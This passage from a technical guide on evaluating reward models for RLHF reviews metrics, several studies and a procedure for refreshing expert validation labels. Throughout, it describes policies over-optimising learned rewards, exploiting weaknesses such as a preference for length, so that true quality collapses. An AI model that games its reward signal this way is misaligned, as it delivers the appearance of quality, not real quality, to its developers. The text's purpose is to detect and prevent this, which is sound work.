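Doubling every score changes the log loss but none of the other three metrics. This makes log loss useful for deciding when to stop training a reward model, since growing overconfidence is a warning sign, but less suitable for comparing models whose scores have different scales.

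In the running example, the developer can calculate accuracy, log loss, a rank correlation and how often the model picks the expert's favourite, all without buying more labels.

### How well the metrics predicted trained policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same preferences, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect proxies, which gave 90 pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and compared its gain in true reward with that of a policy optimised on the true reward.

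The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Policies trained on reward models with similar accuracy still differed considerably in performance.

They also compared metrics on five responses per prompt. The table shows rank correlations with policy performance.

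| Metric | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Pair accuracy, five responses | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Within-prompt correlation, five responses | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Best of five | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Calibration error | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The first four are too close to separate, given margins of 0.01 to 0.05. Calibration error, which measures how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right, was almost useless. Wen and colleagues didn't test log loss, which depends on both calibration and ordering.

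For a fixed number of labelled responses, adding responses per prompt generally improved the prediction of policy performance more than adding prompts. The number of comparisons is a closer measure of the expert time needed, and when that was fixed instead, extra responses per prompt helped for best-of-n but made no significant difference for PPO. Labelling one pair from each of many prompts, as advised earlier, therefore still seems reasonable for a reward model that will be used in reinforcement learning.

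*RewardBench 2* compared many more reward models. Each item has one correct response and, in most categories, three wrong ones. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of best-of-16 selection. The results for PPO, with 17 reward models, were very different.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own model family, with matching training prompts | 50 to 69 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
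| Three deliberately bad ones | 6 to 42 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Five from another model family or with other training prompts | 66 to 73 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

The policy scored 54.1 before training. Training on the reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised this to only 54.5, while training on one with a benchmark score of 49.8 raised it to 60.2. Yet the model with the highest benchmark score was also the best of the 17 for best-of-16 selection. The benchmark could identify very bad reward models but not rank the decent ones, much as Konyushkova and colleagues found with robots. The results for the nine may be flat partly because the researchers reported each policy's best checkpoint. A developer without the true reward wouldn't know when to stop training, and policies trained on some of the nine might over-optimise sooner than others.

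Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from taking validation responses from the policy's base model, which seems to conflict with these results. But all their reward models started from the same model as the policy, so their experiments could not test the effect of a mismatch between model families.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine reward models to choose preferred and rejected responses to 8,000 prompts. They then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's choices with DPO, which adjusts the policy directly from preference pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting policies in 12,190 votes.

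Frick, Li and colleagues found in *Preference Proxy Evaluations* that pair accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of these votes. How well a reward model ranked 20 existing AI systems had almost no correlation with the votes. The correlation for accuracy was highest, at 0.80, when they gave most weight to the categories of prompt where each reward model was weakest. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any category. However, they tested only nine reward models, so the 95% interval for that correlation is about 0.3 to 0.96, and they found this weighting by trying several.

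Only five of the nine reward models produced a policy that scored above the untrained one. DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, so it tests over-optimisation less severely than reinforcement learning does. When Frick and colleagues simulated best-of-n selection on coding problems, many reward models picked worse answers as n increased.

The three studies support using pair accuracy to reject bad reward models and to choose one for best-of-n selection. For reinforcement learning, the developer should also report accuracy on the type of case where the reward model does worst, and prefer a reward model built on the policy's model family. The developer still needs to check the trained policy, whatever these metrics show.

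### Why accuracy can't determine the outcome

Wen and colleagues also worked out a case in which accuracy would be enough. Suppose that the learned score is the true reward plus independent noise, that both follow normal distributions, and that the true reward accounts for a share s of the score's variance. Their result simplifies to

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π

At 70% accuracy, s is 0.35, so each extra point of learned score adds 0.35 points of true reward on average. The true reward grows more slowly than the learned score but never falls.

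In the experiments, the true reward often fell. With one gold model there was almost no decline, while with another the true reward fell for nearly all the copies, at similar levels of accuracy. Real errors tend to share a cause, such as a preference for length, rather than being independent noise, and the policy can learn to exploit that cause.

### Checking the reward model during training

A score measured at the start can't predict the whole run, so the developer can collect new labels as the policy changes. Ye and Benton (2026) tested this on two tasks in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with 500 prompts for training and 150 for evaluation. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments, with about 300 proposals for training and 60 for testing. A stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5, stood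 in for the human expert and gave each output a written critique and a score from 0 to 100.

For the reward model, Ye and Benton used another copy of the policy's base model, which they either prompted or fine-tuned to grade like the expert.

1. The expert grades new outputs from the current policy.
2. The stronger model turns ten graded outputs into a rubric, a list of criteria that tells the reward model how to grade. It does this 10 or 20 times, with different results.
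3. The researchers measure how well each rubric agrees with the expert on 800 validation outputs for stories (50 prompts with 16 outputs each) or 960 for plans (60 prompts with 16 each). They average the grades from the best three rubrics.
4. The policy trains on these grades for 50 steps.
5. The expert grades 100 new outputs. If the average has not fallen by a standard deviation or more, training continues. Otherwise, the process restarts from step 1.

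Ye and Benton compared each result with that of a policy trained directly on the expert's scores. That policy gained 39 points on stories and 18 on plans. The table shows what share of this gain each method recovered and how many times fewer expert labels it used.

| Reward model | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Basic grading prompt, no expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer | About 35%, 30 times fewer |
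| Fine-tuned on critiques, fewer labels | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on critiques, more labels | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

The rubrics did no better than the basic prompt on plans. The work on stories used about 3,000 expert labels, and most of the labels for prompted reward models went to tracking over-optimisation and choosing between candidates. Writing a rubric took ten graded outputs, while choosing one took 800. If a person needed ten minutes to grade each story, grading 800 would take about 133 hours.

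Resampling prompts and outputs showed that it takes about a thousand expert scores to measure agreement reliably, and the rubrics' correlations with the expert differed by only about 0.1 either way. The running example has 160 responses in total, too few for the same comparison.

Ye and Benton tried two ways to choose which outputs the expert graded. One picked the outputs on which the reward model's own grades varied most, and the other picked those on which the model disagreed most with the expert. Neither led to better agreement than a random selection from the same pool of about 100. Two rubrics written from the same examples differed more from each other than the selection methods' averages did. A rubric can use only a few examples, though, so this result may not apply to a reward model that trains on hundreds of chosen labels.

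The experiments also included an ordinary reward model trained only on the expert's numerical scores. With as many labels as the largest fine-tuning run on critiques, it led to over-optimisation within 200 steps in every round. Most developers use this kind of reward model, so they may need to check more often than once every few hundred steps.

The strongest evidence for refreshing validation labels comes from a further test on stories. Ye and Benton took the fine-tuned reward models from successive rounds and used each to train a new policy from scratch. After several hundred steps, the reward models from later rounds agreed with the expert better than the earlier ones did, and only they recovered the full gain. A validation set from the starting policy would not have shown this difference, because all the reward models agreed with the expert about equally well on outputs close to that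 policy's.

These results come from two tasks, with one or two runs per method and a language model as the expert. Human experts may be less consistent, which would raise the number of labels needed.

### Advantage correlation

Ye and Benton measured agreement by comparing advantages. An output's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the policy's outputs for the same prompt. Let π be the probability of an output under the current policy and R the expert's reward for it. Let A be the output's advantage computed from the expert's rewards, and B its advantage computed from the reward model's. The average expert reward for a prompt is the sum of π × R over all possible outputs.

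A small training step makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If η is the step size, the change in probability is roughly

change in π = η × π × B

The change in the average expert reward is therefore

η × (sum of π × B × R) = η × (average of A × B)

The last step works because B averages zero for each prompt, so subtracting the average expert reward from R does not change the average of its product with B. Dividing the average of A × B by the product of their standard deviations gives the correlation between A and B, and averaging this over prompts gives the advantage correlation. When it is positive, training on the reward model's scores should usually raise the expert reward.

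But the expert's reward can fall even for a very small step, because averaging correlations gives every prompt the same weight. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 on one prompt, where the expert's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and −0.2 on another, where the standard deviation is 10. The average correlation is 0.3. If the training algorithm rescales the reward model's advantages to a standard deviation of 1, as many do, the expected change in expert reward is proportional to (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10)/2, or −0.2.

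The approximation also becomes less reliable as training changes the policy. In later rounds of the story experiment with rubrics, the correlation was sometimes positive while the expert's reward fell. Even an estimate based on the actual training gradients mostly predicted gains during these falls. Ye and Benton suggest that quality improves only gradually but can collapse suddenly when outputs become incoherent or too long. In one run, the expert's reward dropped sharply when the stories became extremely long and switched languages.

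### Validation prompts taken from the evaluation set

In the story experiment, the 50 validation prompts came from the 150 evaluation prompts. The policy never trained on them, but they helped determine which rubrics it trained on, so the reported score may contain some selection bias.

The effect is probably small. If it raised the score on the 50 prompts by 3 points, the average over all 150 would rise by 1 point, or 2.6% of the 39-point gap. This wouldn't change the conclusion that rubrics recovered about a third of the gap, but it could reverse a close comparison between two methods. Stopping at the checkpoint with the highest expert reward also adds some selection bias, including for the basic prompt. Reporting results on the other 100 prompts separately would show whether the choice of rubrics had inflated the score.

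The paper doesn't state whether the 60 validation prompts for plans were the same as the 60 test proposals. If they were, every prompt used for the final estimate had already been used for validation.

### Refreshing the validation labels

A developer who trains a policy on a learned reward can adapt this approach to preference labels.

1. Before training, set aside prompts that represent the conditions of use. Divide them into prompts for checks and prompts for the final test, and use neither group to train the policy.
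2. Save the policy at regular intervals. At each check, draw some of the check prompts at random and generate two responses from the current policy and one from the last version that passed.
3. Ask the expert, without revealing the source, to compare one current response with the older one. This tests the policy directly.
4. Ask the expert to compare the two current responses, and see whether the reward model orders them correctly.
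5. If the current policy wins about half of its comparisons or more, continue. If it clearly loses, return to the saved version, because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse.
6. If the policy has got worse, or the reward model's accuracy on the new pairs has dropped sharply, add the new labels to the training set and retrain the reward model. Collect other labels to validate it.
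7. After all choices are final, compare the finished policy with the original one on the test prompts.

With 100 comparisons between policies, the win rate has a standard error of 5 points, so a win rate below 40% is strong evidence of decline. With 50 comparisons, the threshold is about 36%. Several checks in a row can miss a slow decline, so every second or third check should also compare the policy with a much earlier version. Between checks, the developer can watch for changes in the length, language and repetition of outputs without expert labels.

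Judging the reward model only by the policy it trains would be a mistake. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that the policy also depends on the training algorithm and its settings, so the fourth step tests the reward model separately. The paper adds that human approval is both the training signal and the test. An expert who overlooks invented quotations in the training pairs will probably overlook them in the checks too.

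### When to keep old labels

An old label still correctly records what the expert preferred, unless the expert's standard has changed. Whether it is still useful for validation depends on what the validation is for.

| Purpose | Can the developer use old labels? |
|---|---|
| Training the next reward model | Yes |
| Checking that a new reward model still handles earlier outputs | Yes, if no reward model has trained on them |
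| Choosing a reward model for the next stage of training | Only if the responses resemble the current policy's |
| Finding out whether the policy has got worse | No |
| Testing the final policy | No |

Ye and Benton kept old labelled outputs in a pool and drew validation outputs from it. This saves money, but a rubric can then score well by matching the expert's labels on outputs that the policy no longer produces.

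To test whether the current policy's responses resemble the old ones, the developer can generate new responses to the old prompts, train a small classifier to tell old from new, and measure its accuracy on separate prompts. If the classifier does little better than chance, the old labels are probably safe to keep. Importance weights are rarely a practical alternative for long responses. If the current policy gives each of 500 tokens a probability only 1% higher than the old policy did, the response's weight is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145.

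Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, measured how quickly the set of relevant labels changes. From about 75,000 old preference pairs, they selected up to 2,000 that were closest in style to the current policy's responses, retrained the reward model on them, and trained the policy again. Only 51 to 71% of the selected prompts stayed the same between the first and second rounds, depending on the selection rule. After the second round, these policies beat one trained with 2,000 ordinary pairs in 53 to 59% of comparisons, though the policies were small GPT-2 models and another language model judged the outputs.

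A filter that selects training pairs by their resemblance to the current policy's outputs needs more care in validation. Keeping a pair because its preferred response resembles those outputs would leave out cases where the policy now writes something the expert rejects. The developer should apply the filter without looking at the labels and include some new pairs in every validation set. If the reward model is much less accurate on the new pairs than on the old ones, the old ones should no longer influence the choice.
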